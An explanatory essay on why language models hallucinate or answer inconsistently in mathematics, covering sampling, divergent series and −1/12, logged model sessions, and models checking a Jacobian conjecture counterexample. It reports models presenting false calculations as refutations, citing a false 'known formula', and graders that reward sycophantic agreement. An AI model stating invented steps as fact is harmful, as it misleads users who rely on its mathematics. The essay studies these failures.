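# Hallucination and Inconsistent Reasoning by Language Models in Mathematics: Missing Understanding or Sensitivity to Framing?

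## Hallucination, inconsistency and four explanations of a wrong answer

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece. They sometimes state false things fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination, and they sometimes give answers that contradict one another. Mathematics is useful for studying both faults because a calculation usually settles whether an answer is right, and programs called proof checkers accept a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. Disagreements are therefore usually about why a model failed rather than whether it did.

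By December 2026 the argument had become harder to settle, because language models were also doing mathematics at the highest level. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge wrote it for the proof checker Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet when *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on elementary tasks, no model got all of them right every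 time. Most of the wrong answers, however, came from misreading images, and the best model was nearly perfect on the mathematical and symbolic tasks.

Such failures may occur because the model never had the concept and its successes come from resemblance to text it has seen. Or the model may be able to solve the problem but do so only when the question is suitably worded. More mundanely, the wrong answer may be due to chance or a badly posed question. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how a model arrives at an answer.

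### How a language model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability of coming next is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the temperature, is a positive number that the operator chooses. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts again. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end.

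Suppose the text so far ends in "17 × 4 =" and only three tokens have scores high enough to matter: 68 with a score of 5, 58 with 2, and 64 with 1. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The probability of 68, the right answer, drops to 73.6% at T = 2 and rises to 99.7% at T = 0.5. The scores are invented, but they illustrate a general effect of sampling, which is that the same unchanged model, given the same prompt, can write the right answer nearly always and a wrong one occasionally.

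As T approaches zero, the program always takes the top-scoring token, so the answers should stop varying. Some variation can remain because computers round numbers and the order in which the hardware adds them can differ between runs, which is occasionally enough to swap two tokens that were almost tied.

The scores come from training. In the first and longest phase, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next more probable. The model therefore learns which continuations are likely, and a likely continuation need not be true. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with a miniature language model trained only on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, a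 game of sliding numbered tiles into order. The model solved almost every scrambled board but failed on a board one move from completion, giving its first wrong moves a probability above 97%. Nearly all the boards in its training data were well scrambled, so it had rarely seen a nearly finished one. A model this small is weak evidence about large models, but it does show that a token can have a high probability and still be wrong.

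In later training, the model instead writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable. The grader may be a person who says which of two answers is better, another model that imitates such judgements, or, in mathematics, a program that compares the final number with a key or runs a proof checker. The model then no longer simply imitates its training text, and much of its behaviour depends on what the grader evaluates. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to one that reaches the right answer despite an invalid step. A human grader who likes to be agreed with may give higher scores to answers that agree with them.

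Most current models also write out intermediate steps, or "chains of thought", which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as streams of text that a model emits on the way to an answer. The model writes them one token at a time, as already described, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. For 17 × 24 it might write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. Each line leaves less work for the next, so a multiplication that the model could not do in one step becomes a series of small calculations.

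The same property carries mistakes forward. If the draw at the second line is 58, the next line will probably read 340 + 58 = 398, which is correct arithmetic on a false premise. Long derivations give more chances for this. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being right, all the steps in a fifty-step derivation would be right only about 60% of the time. That figure is too low for current models, which often go back and correct an earlier line, but it shows why a small error rate per step can matter in a long proof.

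### Errors, hallucinations and inconsistencies

The product 17 × 24, which is 408, illustrates the difference between error, hallucination and inconsistency. If a model replies that the answer is perhaps 398 but that it has not worked it out, it has made an error but has not hallucinated, because it does not present the number as established. If it writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, so 17 × 24 = 398, it has made an error and also hallucinated, because it states the false step 17 × 4 = 58 as fact. If it gives 408 for 17 × 24 and 398 for 24 × 17, its answers are inconsistent.

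A hallucination is a fluent and confident output that is false or unsupported. In mathematics it is usually an invalid step, an invented result or a proof of something untrue. The final answer can still be right. For example, a model that correctly answers 408 but attributes the answer to a theorem that does not exist has hallucinated the theorem.

Authors word the definition differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines hallucination broadly as "plausible yet nonfactual content", and distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material in the prompt, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with training data or reality. Treating n as odd in a proof when the prompt defines it as even would be an intrinsic hallucination, and the invented theorem would be an extrinsic one.

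Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that all such definitions depend on a standard of truth that authors often leave unstated. They ask whoever judges an output to specify a reference world, which determines what is true in that case, and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a model is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives and is given a passage with his Baker Street address. A reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address contradicts the passage, so a researcher who studies summaries might call it a hallucination, while one who studies general knowledge might call it correct.

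In mathematics, the reference world is the set of definitions, axioms and conventions in force, which is usually, though not always, clearer than in other subjects. Liu and colleagues' definition of hallucination is a little lenient for proofs. It treats a lemma that nobody has proved or refuted as unknown, so the lemma counts as a hallucination only if the model also says that somebody has proved it. But an argument that rests on such a lemma is not a proof, so it seems better to count unsupported steps along with false ones.

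A model's answers to the same question, or to logically linked questions, are inconsistent when they cannot all be true. Some authors use the term more broadly. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, also counts answers that contradict a knowledge base, which makes ordinary false answers inconsistent too. The narrower sense is more useful here because it can be checked without an answer key. Someone who does not know what 17 × 24 is can still see that 408 and 398 cannot both be right.

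Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, review the main types, and most of them have a plain arithmetic counterpart:

- Negational consistency: a model that affirms "408 is divisible by 17" should deny "408 is not divisible by 17".
- Symmetric consistency: swapping the inputs of a symmetric question should leave the answer alone, as with 17 × 24 and 24 × 17.
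- Transitive consistency: a model that accepts that 408 is greater than 398, and 398 greater than 390, should accept that 408 is greater than 390.
- Semantic consistency: two questions with the same meaning should get the same answer.

Novikova and colleagues point out that a model can be consistent and wrong. A model that always gives 398 for that product is wrong, but its answers agree with each other. They also distinguish two ways of testing for inconsistency, rewording the input and repeating it unchanged. They warn that repeating it at a high temperature may exaggerate the problem, because the program then draws tokens that it would rarely draw at a lower temperature.

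The framing of a question is everything in the prompt that can change without changing the mathematics, including the wording, the names, the order of the sentences, the surrounding text, and whatever the user seems to believe. "What is 17 × 24?" and "A baker fills 24 boxes with 17 rolls each; how many rolls is that?" differ only in framing. Adding that a friend got 398 also changes only the framing. Changing 24 to 25 is a small edit, but it is not a change of framing because it changes the right answer.

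### Four explanations and what they predict

Suppose that a model gives a wrong answer, or two answers that conflict. There are four main candidates for the cause.

| Explanation | What has gone wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing understanding | The model lacks the concept or procedure | Failure under every wording, apart from cases that closely resemble training text |
| Framing sensitivity | The model can solve the problem, but only under some framings | Success under some wordings and failure under others |
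| Run-to-run variation | Sampling or the execution of the computation changes the output | Different answers to an identical prompt |
| Under-specified question | The correct answer depends on a convention that the question omits | Different answers, each right under some convention |

In this table, "understanding" a concept means applying it correctly across the cases it covers, including the awkward ones. Philosophers dispute whether a machine that met this standard would understand anything in a fuller sense, but the predictions do not depend on the answer.

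Let p(w) be the probability that a model answers correctly when the question has wording w. Missing understanding then means that p(w) is low for every w. Framing sensitivity means that p(w) is high for some wordings and low for others, and run-to-run variation means that p(w) is strictly between 0 and 1 for a fixed wording.

An average score hides these differences. If Model A always solves a problem in one wording and always fails it in a second, while Model B succeeds half the time with either, both score 50%. A user who tries each wording once will see Model B succeed on the first and fail on the second a quarter of the time, and may well conclude that the wording made the difference. Running each wording ten times makes this mistake very unlikely, because Model B would produce ten successes followed by ten failures only about once in a million attempts. Trying each wording only once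 is therefore a poor test of framing sensitivity.

Missing understanding is harder to identify than the table suggests. A model with no general method for multiplication may still give 12 × 12 = 144 under most wordings, because its training text contains that fact thousands of times. Its failures would then depend on how familiar the numbers and wording are, which can look just like framing sensitivity. The two differ in which questions the model gets right. If it lacks the method, it should succeed only with familiar numbers and phrasings, and fail on a product such as 3,847 × 6,129 under any wording. If it gets new products of that size right under even one wording, it has some working method, and its failures under other wordings need a different explanation. Failure under twenty wordings is good evidence that the method is missing, but it is less conclusive, because a twenty-first might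 have worked.

For an under-specified question, p(w) has no definite value because the question doesn't settle which answer is correct. The remainder when −7 is divided by 3 is 2 under the usual convention in number theory, where remainders are never negative, and −1 in several programming languages, which round the quotient towards zero. A model that answers 2 once and −1 another time has not contradicted itself if it followed a different convention each time, although it should have said which one it used. A grader whose key contains only 2 will still mark −1 wrong. Stating the convention in the prompt and asking again tests whether ambiguity is the cause. If the answers now agree, the ambiguity caused the variation; if they still vary, there is also another cause.

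The explanations can combine, and probably often do. Framing can affect which convention a model adopts; for example, a prompt full of computer code makes −1 more likely. Framing can also change a model's chance of success without fixing the outcome, for example from 95% of runs with one wording to 60% with another. When a model reasons in writing, chance can in effect determine the framing, because the model often begins by restating the problem in its own words, which vary from run to run and become part of the context for everything that follows.

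A partial grasp of a concept also doesn't fit neatly in one row. A model might handle remainders well for positive numbers and badly for negative ones. It would then understand part of the concept in the working sense, and whether the missing part shows would depend on which cases the tester tries.

The remedies also differ, which is one reason the diagnosis matters. If each run independently goes wrong 5% of the time, taking the majority answer from three runs gives a wrong result in fewer than 1% of cases. Voting doesn't help when the model always fails under a particular wording. The user then has to reword the question, but no rewording will help if the model lacks the method altogether.

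## Divergent series: when two answers conflict and when they do not

Suppose someone asks a model twice what the infinite series 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … adds up to. The model replies once that the series has no sum and once that its value is −1/12. Two different answers to 17 × 24 always conflict, but these two can both be true because mathematicians use "sum" in more than one sense for infinite series. A model can also write a sentence about −1/12 that sounds like a textbook but is false in every sense of "sum".

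### Three values for 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …

Nobody can add infinitely many numbers, so mathematicians have to define what the sum of a series is. The standard definition uses partial sums, which are the totals after one term, two terms and so on. If the partial sums eventually stay within any chosen distance, however small, of some number s, the series converges and its sum is s. Otherwise it diverges and has no sum. For example, the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … converges to 1. Its partial sums are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, reaching about 0.999 after ten terms.

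The partial sums of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, so this series diverges. Scientific American's *The Paradox of 1* recounts how the Italian monk Guido Grandi investigated it in 1703, long before the standard definition existed, and got two answers by moving the brackets:

(1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + … = 0

1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + … = 1

Brackets do not change a finite sum. In this infinite series, however, the first bracketing uses only the totals after an even number of terms, which are all 0, and the second uses only the totals after an odd number of terms, which are all 1.

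Grandi preferred 1/2, as did Leibniz and Euler, and later definitions made that answer precise. Cesàro summation takes the limit of the averages of the first n partial sums. For this series the averages are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which tend to 1/2. Abel summation, which *Mathematical Methods of Theoretical Physics* (2012) applies to the same series, multiplies the successive terms by 1, x, x² and so on, then takes the limit of the sum as x approaches 1 from below. Here the sum is 1 − x + x² − … = 1/(1 + x), which is about 0.5025 at x = 0.99 and tends to 1/2. Both methods give the ordinary sum whenever a series converges.

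They agree for a simple reason. Suppose a method gives the series the value s, and putting a zero in front makes no difference, so that 0 + 1 − 1 + 1 − … also has the value s. Adding the two series term by term gives 1 + 0 + 0 + …, so 2s = 1. Any method that permits these steps and gives the series a value must therefore give 1/2.

The familiar rule that inserting zeros leaves a sum unchanged also fails. Natiello and Solari (2014), in *Attempting to remove infinites from divergent series*, point out that inserting a zero after every positive term changes the Cesàro value to 2/3. The partial sums become 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, and so on, so two thirds of them are 1.

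Euler reports in *On divergent Series* (2018), a translation of his paper, that his opponents thought the idea of a sum could not be extended to divergent series. The two sides disagreed because nobody had yet settled what it meant to ask for the sum of such a series, not because either had trouble with addition.

### Where −1/12 comes from

The partial sums of 1 + 2 + 3 + … are 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, reaching n(n + 1)/2 after n terms. Plus, a mathematics magazine, gives the total after a thousand terms as 500,500 and after a hundred thousand as 5,000,050,000. The totals eventually exceed any number, so the series diverges to infinity. The averages of the partial sums, used in Cesàro's method, also grow without bound, as does the power series used in Abel's method, x + 2x² + 3x³ + … = x/(1 − x)², as x approaches 1.

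The number −1/12 comes from the Riemann zeta function, which for s greater than 1 is

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …

Putting s = −1 into the right-hand side gives 1 + 2 + 3 + …, but the formula does not apply there because the series diverges. However, ζ can be extended to every other complex number except s = 1 in exactly one way that keeps it differentiable throughout. This is called analytic continuation. Zeta regularisation assigns the extended function's value at −1 to the series.

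Bietenholz (2021), in *From Ramanujan to renormalization*, calculates that value from the alternating series η(s) = 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − …. Subtracting the even-numbered terms of ζ(s) twice turns it into η(s), which gives

η(s) = (1 − 2¹⁻ˢ) ζ(s)

and the relation still holds after the extension. At s = −1 the bracket equals 1 − 4 = −3. The alternating series becomes 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, whose Abel value is 1/4. Therefore −3ζ(−1) = 1/4, and ζ(−1) = −1/12. Bietenholz writes the result with a special sign that means "corresponds to", because an equals sign would suggest an ordinary sum. Cook, in *1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12*, is blunter and calls the equation nonsense if read in the usual way.

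A smoothed sum makes the same number visible without complex analysis. Instead of cutting the series off, multiply the nth term by e^(−εn), where ε is a small positive number, so that later terms gradually fade out. The series now converges, and Attard (2025), in *Divergent Infinite Series*, gives the expansion

Σ n·e^(−εn) = 1/ε² − 1/12 + ε²/240 − …

At ε = 0.1 the first term, 1/ε², is 100, and the total is about 99.917. At ε = 0.01 the total is about 9,999.917. Reducing ε restores more of the original series, and the total grows without limit, but the total minus 1/ε² approaches −1/12.

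Physicists sometimes need that difference. Bietenholz works through a simplified model of the Casimir effect, a force that arises from the energy of empty space. A field on a line vanishes at two points a distance d apart, so between them it can vibrate only in whole numbers of half-waves. Adding the lowest energy of each vibration gives an energy density of π/(2d²) times 1 + 2 + 3 + …. The energy density of an unbounded line is also infinite. Smoothing both densities and subtracting the second from the first cancels the part that grows and leaves −π/(24d²), the same result as replacing the series by −1/12.

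### Why −1/12 cannot behave like an ordinary sum

One might hope for a broader definition of "sum" under which the equation is simply true. Natiello and Solari prove that this is impossible if the definition keeps some basic properties of addition. Their argument needs three rules:

- The method is linear: multiplying every term by a constant multiplies the value by it, and adding or subtracting two series term by term adds or subtracts their values.
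- Putting a zero in front of a series leaves its value unchanged.
- A series with finitely many non-zero terms has its ordinary sum.

Suppose that such a method gives 1 + 2 + 3 + … a finite value s. Then:

1. By the second rule, 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + … also has the value s.
2. Subtracting this from the original, term by term, gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = s − s = 0.
3. By the second rule again, 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 0.
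4. Subtracting once more gives 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.
5. By the third rule, the same series equals 1, so 0 = 1.

The proof never uses the size of s, so it excludes every finite value, −1/12 included.

The smoothed sum avoids the contradiction because it does not follow the second rule. Attard calculates how shifting the series by some number of places changes the constant term, and adding one leading zero changes it from −1/12 to 5/12. Subtracting as in step 2 then gives −1/12 − 5/12 = −1/2 instead of 0. This equals ζ(0), the value that zeta regularisation assigns to 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the method is self-consistent.

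*Ramanujan, Landau and Casimir, divergent series* (2025) reproduces a popular derivation that hides all this. S is the series 1 + 2 + 3 + …, and B is 1 − 2 + 3 − …, which earlier lines have shown to be 1/4. Subtracting B from S leaves 0 + 4 + 0 + 8 + …, which looks like 4S, so −3S = 1/4 and S = −1/12. Every line resembles school algebra, but the derivation drops the zeros between the terms without giving a reason. The step is harmless here because the smoothed series 0 + 4 + 0 + 8 + … does have the constant term −1/3, four times −1/12. Dropping a zero at the front just as freely leads to 0 = 1. The derivation is useful for remembering the number, but it does not prove anything about the sum.

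### Which answers conflict

With these definitions it is possible to mark the replies that a model might give.

| Reply about 1 + 2 + 3 + … | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It diverges | True under the standard definition |
| It equals infinity | Loose wording for the same fact |
| Its zeta-regularised value is −1/12 | True |
| It equals −1/12 | False as an ordinary sum; acceptable as shorthand where the context makes the convention clear |
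| Its partial sums approach −1/12 | False under every convention |

"It diverges" and "its zeta-regularised value is −1/12" are compatible, and a good answer to "What is 1 + 2 + 3 + ⋯?" might include both. A model hallucinates if it states as fact that the partial sums approach −1/12, because they start at 1 and only increase. If a model replies only "−1/12", a reader cannot tell whether it is using a convention or making a mistake about addition, but asking what the partial sums do will usually reveal which.

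Two opposed arguments may contain no mathematical disagreement. Lenz, a fact-checking site, had one AI advocate argue that the series equals −1/12 and another argue that it does not. Both accepted the zeta value and argued over what "sum" is allowed to mean.

Math Scholar's *How effective are current AI models on mathematical research problems?* (2026) tested several models on an infinite series. DeepSeek's derivation produced the integral of 1/(1 − x) from 0 to 1, which diverges because stopping at 1 − δ gives ln(1/δ), and this grows without bound as δ shrinks. DeepSeek acknowledged the divergence, tersely dismissed it, and then cited a "known formula" that is false. In the Casimir calculation, the physicist identifies a second infinite quantity that cancels the first. DeepSeek gave no such reason for dismissing the divergence, so its answer was wrong rather than the result of an unusual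 convention.

### A set of prompts

The series can serve as a small diagnostic test. Four prompts put the same symbols in different surroundings:

| Prompt | A correct response |
|---|---|
| "What is 1 + 2 + 3 + …?" | It diverges; mentioning −1/12 as a regularised value is optional |
| "Calculus exam: does 1 + 2 + 3 + … converge? If so, find its sum." | It diverges |
| "In a string-theory calculation of vacuum energy, what value replaces 1 + 2 + 3 + …?" | −1/12, by zeta regularisation |
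| "Prove that 1 + 2 + 3 + … = −1/12." | The equation is false for ordinary sums; here is a proof that ζ(−1) = −1/12 |

The exam and the string-theory question imply different conventions and so have different right answers, which means a change of answer between them is not by itself evidence of framing sensitivity. To test for framing sensitivity, each prompt needs a second version that adds the sentence "By the value of a series I mean only the limit of its partial sums." All four new versions then share one convention, and the correct response to each is "there is no such limit." (The request for a proof now asks for a proof of something false, which adds a further pressure that a later section covers.) The tester should put each version to the model in, say, twenty separate conversations.

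If under-specification is the cause, the answers to the original prompts will differ, and adding the sentence will make the differences disappear. In the original prompts, −1/12 will probably be common in the string-theory context, rare in the exam, and somewhere in between for the bare question.

If the model is sensitive to framing, some differences will remain. It might correctly say in the exam that the partial sums grow without bound, but claim in nearly every conversation about string theory that they tend to −1/12.

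If the cause were run-to-run variation, the model would give both answers to the same prompt, even with the convention stated, and in roughly the same proportions whatever the context. Twenty conversations are enough to notice a common fault, but they have more than a one-in-three chance of missing an error that occurs in 5% of conversations.

This series is so famous that missing understanding could go unnoticed, as with 12 × 12 = 144. Bietenholz mentions one YouTube discussion of it with over 2.4 million views. A fifth prompt should therefore require the same ideas for a less familiar series. One example is "Can a summation method that obeys these three rules give a finite value to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …?", followed by the rules used in the proof above.

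The answer is yes, though someone who had memorised only the conclusion of that proof would probably say no. Call the value x. Doubling every term and putting a zero in front gives 0 + 2 + 4 + 8 + …, whose value is 2x. Subtracting this from the original leaves 1 + 0 + 0 + …, so x − 2x = 1 and x = −1. *Some paradoxes of Infinity revisited* (Sergeyev, 2023) presents much the same derivation as a paradox, since it gives a negative value to a series of positive terms. But the derivation does not lead to 0 = 1, and the formula 1 + z + z² + … = 1/(1 − z), extended to z = 2, also gives −1. A model that recites the zeta explanation perfectly but fails on this series and others like it, under every wording, probably lacks the concept. One wrong answer would be much weaker evidence, since the fifth question is also harder than the other four.

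### Logged answers

No one appears to have published a systematic study that repeatedly gives such prompts to named models. The series is therefore useful here for telling the explanations apart, but it is not evidence for any of them.

The closest thing to data is a few logged sessions on a tool made by the startup Opper. According to the tool's March 2026 launch announcement, *Show HN*, a user enters a question with a list of allowed answers, and the chosen models answer independently under the same conditions. In an optional second round, the models see each other's reasoning and can change their votes.

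In Opper's *Is 1 + 2 + 3 + ... equal to -1/12?*, an undated session from the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro all voted "No", and each explained that −1/12 is a regularised value, not an ordinary sum. These models could evidently give the standard explanation. But a yes-or-no question about equality is close to the exam prompt, the recorded votes followed a discussion, and one session is not enough to tell how often the same model would answer differently.

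Three other sessions concern a smaller ambiguity, whether the natural numbers include 0. Authors differ on this; Sergeyev, for instance, leaves 0 out but notes that many now include it. In Opper's *What do "natural numbers" start with?*, all six models gave 1 as their final answer. In Opper's *N means*, where N is the usual symbol for the same set, five of the six settled on the definition that includes 0, and only GPT-5.4 kept to 1. Either answer is right under some convention, but a sensible textbook would use the same convention for the phrase and the symbol.

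Opper's combined question, *What do "natural numbers" start with? How about the set ℕ?*, made the conflict explicit, but five models still answered 1 and 0 respectively. GPT-5.4 was one of them, although it had chosen 1 in both separate sessions. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the phrase and the symbol are synonyms and called the split an "AI compromise", but it had given the split answers when the questions were asked separately.

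The models seem to have chosen a convention based on the wording, since the phrase suggests a school lesson and the symbol suggests formal mathematics. But Claude Opus 4.6 first voted 0 for the phrase and 1 for the symbol, the reverse of the majority, and switched both votes after the discussion. This complicates the explanation, though it could be chance. Several runs without the discussion, some with the convention stated, would help settle it.

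### Controlled studies of under-specified questions

In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) ran the kind of controlled test that these sessions lack, on models now several generations old. They used integer sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 if the rule is 4x + 3, starting at x = 1. It continues with a second 15 if the rule is to multiply x by 3, write the result in binary and set the last two digits to 1, starting at x = 2.

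Researchers asked a model for the next number in a sequence in one conversation and for the rule in another. They then checked whether the rule generated both the sequence and the number. The answers 15 and 4x + 3 are each defensible alone but inconsistent together. Every prompt listed the possible rules, so a model could in principle see the ambiguity, and the sampling temperature was zero.

The pairs matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimated that the rates would have been only about 9%, 10% and 15% if the models had chosen separately and at random among valid answers. So the models mostly chose the same reading in both conversations, although neither prompt required it. Telling the models to choose consistently, give the most likely answer or choose at random made little difference. Not all the mismatches come from switching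 between valid readings, since even GPT-4 found the exact rule for only 59% of the unambiguous sequences.

Bartsch and colleagues also examined the probabilities behind the answers of text-davinci-003, the only one of the three models for which these were available. The valid continuations that the model had not chosen usually still ranked above every invalid one. A model that always answers 19 at temperature zero may therefore sometimes answer 15 at a higher temperature, which would look like random error to a user even though both answers are legitimate. Asking the models whether their answers agreed was not a reliable check, because the two older models overestimated their own consistency and GPT-4 underestimated it.

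Later work has mostly asked whether models notice that a question is incomplete. *QuestBench* (2025) distinguishes questions that lack information from questions whose words have several meanings. It illustrates the first kind with a problem that says Janet had some eggs and ate one, then asks how many she has now. No convention will supply the missing number, so the right response is to ask for it. Ouyang (2025), in *TREECUT*, generated similar word problems by deleting a necessary condition from solvable ones, and found that models including GPT-4o and o3-mini often hallucinated confident answers. The question about 1 + 2 + 3 + … has all its numbers and lacks only a definition of "sum", so answering −1/12 might not be a hallucination.

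A model may recognise an ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models that could identify ambiguous questions when asked to judge them rarely pointed out the ambiguity or asked what the user meant when answering. Supplying retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. The prompt set should therefore include a separate question about whether "What is 1 + 2 + 3 + …?" has more than one reasonable reading. A model that answers this well but replies "−1/12" to the bare question can recognise the ambiguity but failed to mention it.

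There is also a limit to what such a question can reveal. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the readings a question permits from those a particular model can produce, and argues that a model can act meaningfully only on the readings it can produce. A model that had never learned about zeta regularisation would answer "it diverges" to every prompt in the set. It would look consistent, and only the string-theory prompt would reveal the missing reading.

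## Single reported failures and what they can show

Most reports of failure describe a single case in which someone asked a model one question, found the answer surprising and posted it. Like a case report in medicine, such a report can establish that something happens and suggest why, but not how often, because nobody counted the cases in which it did not happen. Three well-known mathematical examples differ a good deal in how much they reveal.

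### A digit puzzle with seven solutions

In Computational Complexity's *ChatGPT gets an easy math problem wrong (I got it right)* (2026), posted on 22 February, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch describes a puzzle in which each letter stands for a digit:

ABCDE + BCDE + CDE + DE + E = 20320

Gasarch assumed that A is not zero and that different letters may stand for the same digit. He found seven solutions by hand, then asked the free version of ChatGPT for all the solutions in case he had missed any. ChatGPT's answer left out some of the seven he had found.

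The puzzle needs only place value and patience. Adding up the columns and dividing by 5 gives

2000A + 400B + 60C + 8D + E = 4064

If A is 2, the other letters must contribute 64, which gives 20080, 20078 and 20104. If A is 1 and B is 5, the remaining letters must again contribute 64, which gives 15080, 15078 and 15104. The last solution, 14754, has A = 1 and B = 4.

Cases are easy to miss. One of the blog's readers admitted missing the solutions with E = 0 after reasoning that four times D cannot end in 2 because 2 is not a multiple of 4. But four times 8 is 32, so this mistake rules out both 20080 and 15080. A person can make it and still understand addition, and the model's omissions are equally weak evidence of missing understanding. Gasarch himself thought that ChatGPT's approach was right and would have earned a student lots of partial credit.

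Gasarch's co-blogger, Lance Fortnow, gave the puzzle to the paid version of ChatGPT, which wrote a program to check all 90,000 candidates and found all seven solutions. A search that small is instant and cannot miss a solution. Fortnow also asked for a solution by logic, and ChatGPT "did just fine". A commenter reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking also got the puzzle right.

Any of several differences besides understanding could explain why the better model solved the puzzle and the free one did not, and so could chance. The failure Gasarch reported was about three months old when he posted it, and he could only guess that the model had been GPT-5.1. The successful attempts used a different product, sometimes a different method, and perhaps different wording. Another commenter suggested that someone might have published a solution in the meantime, since the puzzle had circulated on LinkedIn.

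The puzzle is also under-specified. The person who first posed it allowed A to be zero, which adds an eighth solution, 09754. Gasarch added the remark about repeated digits only after publishing his post. Many puzzles of this kind require different letters to stand for different digits, and under that rule only 15078 and 09754 remain. A model could therefore correctly report one, two, seven or eight solutions, depending on the rules it assumed. Gasarch's description suggests that ChatGPT overlooked some cases, but a report that a model "found only one solution" would not by itself show that it had made a mistake.

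### Fourteen models and a disproved conjecture

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a formula that disproves the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1939. The blogger Max Woolf then gave the formula to 14 models from different laboratories, without web search, to see whether they would accept it. This comparison is more informative than the digit puzzle because every model received the same prompt and the correct verdict is certain.

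The formula turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three others:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

One of the two things to check is that different inputs can give the same output, so the output does not determine the input. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term except the first z contains x or y. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2. Then u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, while v and w are 0, so the output is again (−1/4, 0, 0).

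The other check concerns the Jacobian determinant, a number calculated from how fast u, v and w change as x, y and z change. Its size is the factor by which the formula multiplies the volume of a very small region. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the formula is reversible within a small enough region. The conjecture held that a polynomial formula whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible everywhere, with a polynomial inverse. The determinant of Alpöge's formula is −2 everywhere.

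The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, although the formula looks miraculous. The determinant of a formula of this size could in general contain 1,329 terms that vary with x, y and z, but here they all cancel. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

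Woolf's prompt began "Help, I think I found a counter example to the Jacobian conjecture" and then gave the formula, its determinant and three inputs with the same output. Seven models confirmed the counterexample: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7 Max, Muse Spark 1.1 and Seed 2.0 Lite. Five (GLM 5.2, Mercury 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1) rejected it on the grounds that the determinant was not constant. MiniMax M3 reached its length limit without answering, and Claude Opus 4.8 requested more information.

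The five rejections were hallucinations, since each model presented a false calculation as a refutation. The errors may have been slips in long algebra, but the models may also have been predisposed to reject the claim, because their training text described the conjecture as open and strangers who claim to have settled famous problems are nearly always wrong. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) asked an unidentified version of Claude what mathematicians had expected before the counterexample, and Claude replied that no counterexample existed, even though the question presupposed one. The question did not include the formula, so this answer was out of date rather than badly reasoned.

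Some doubt is reasonable even after a successful check. Suppose, as an invented example, that one claimed counterexample in 100,000 is genuine, and that a model's check always passes a genuine one but also passes one false claim in 1,000. Then only about 1% of the claims that pass are genuine. Among claims that also pass a second, independent check with the same error rate, about 91% are genuine. A model might therefore sensibly check such a result several times. One user had reported that Claude Code verified the claimed counterexample in seven different ways. However, a low prior probability does not justify asserting that the determinant varies.

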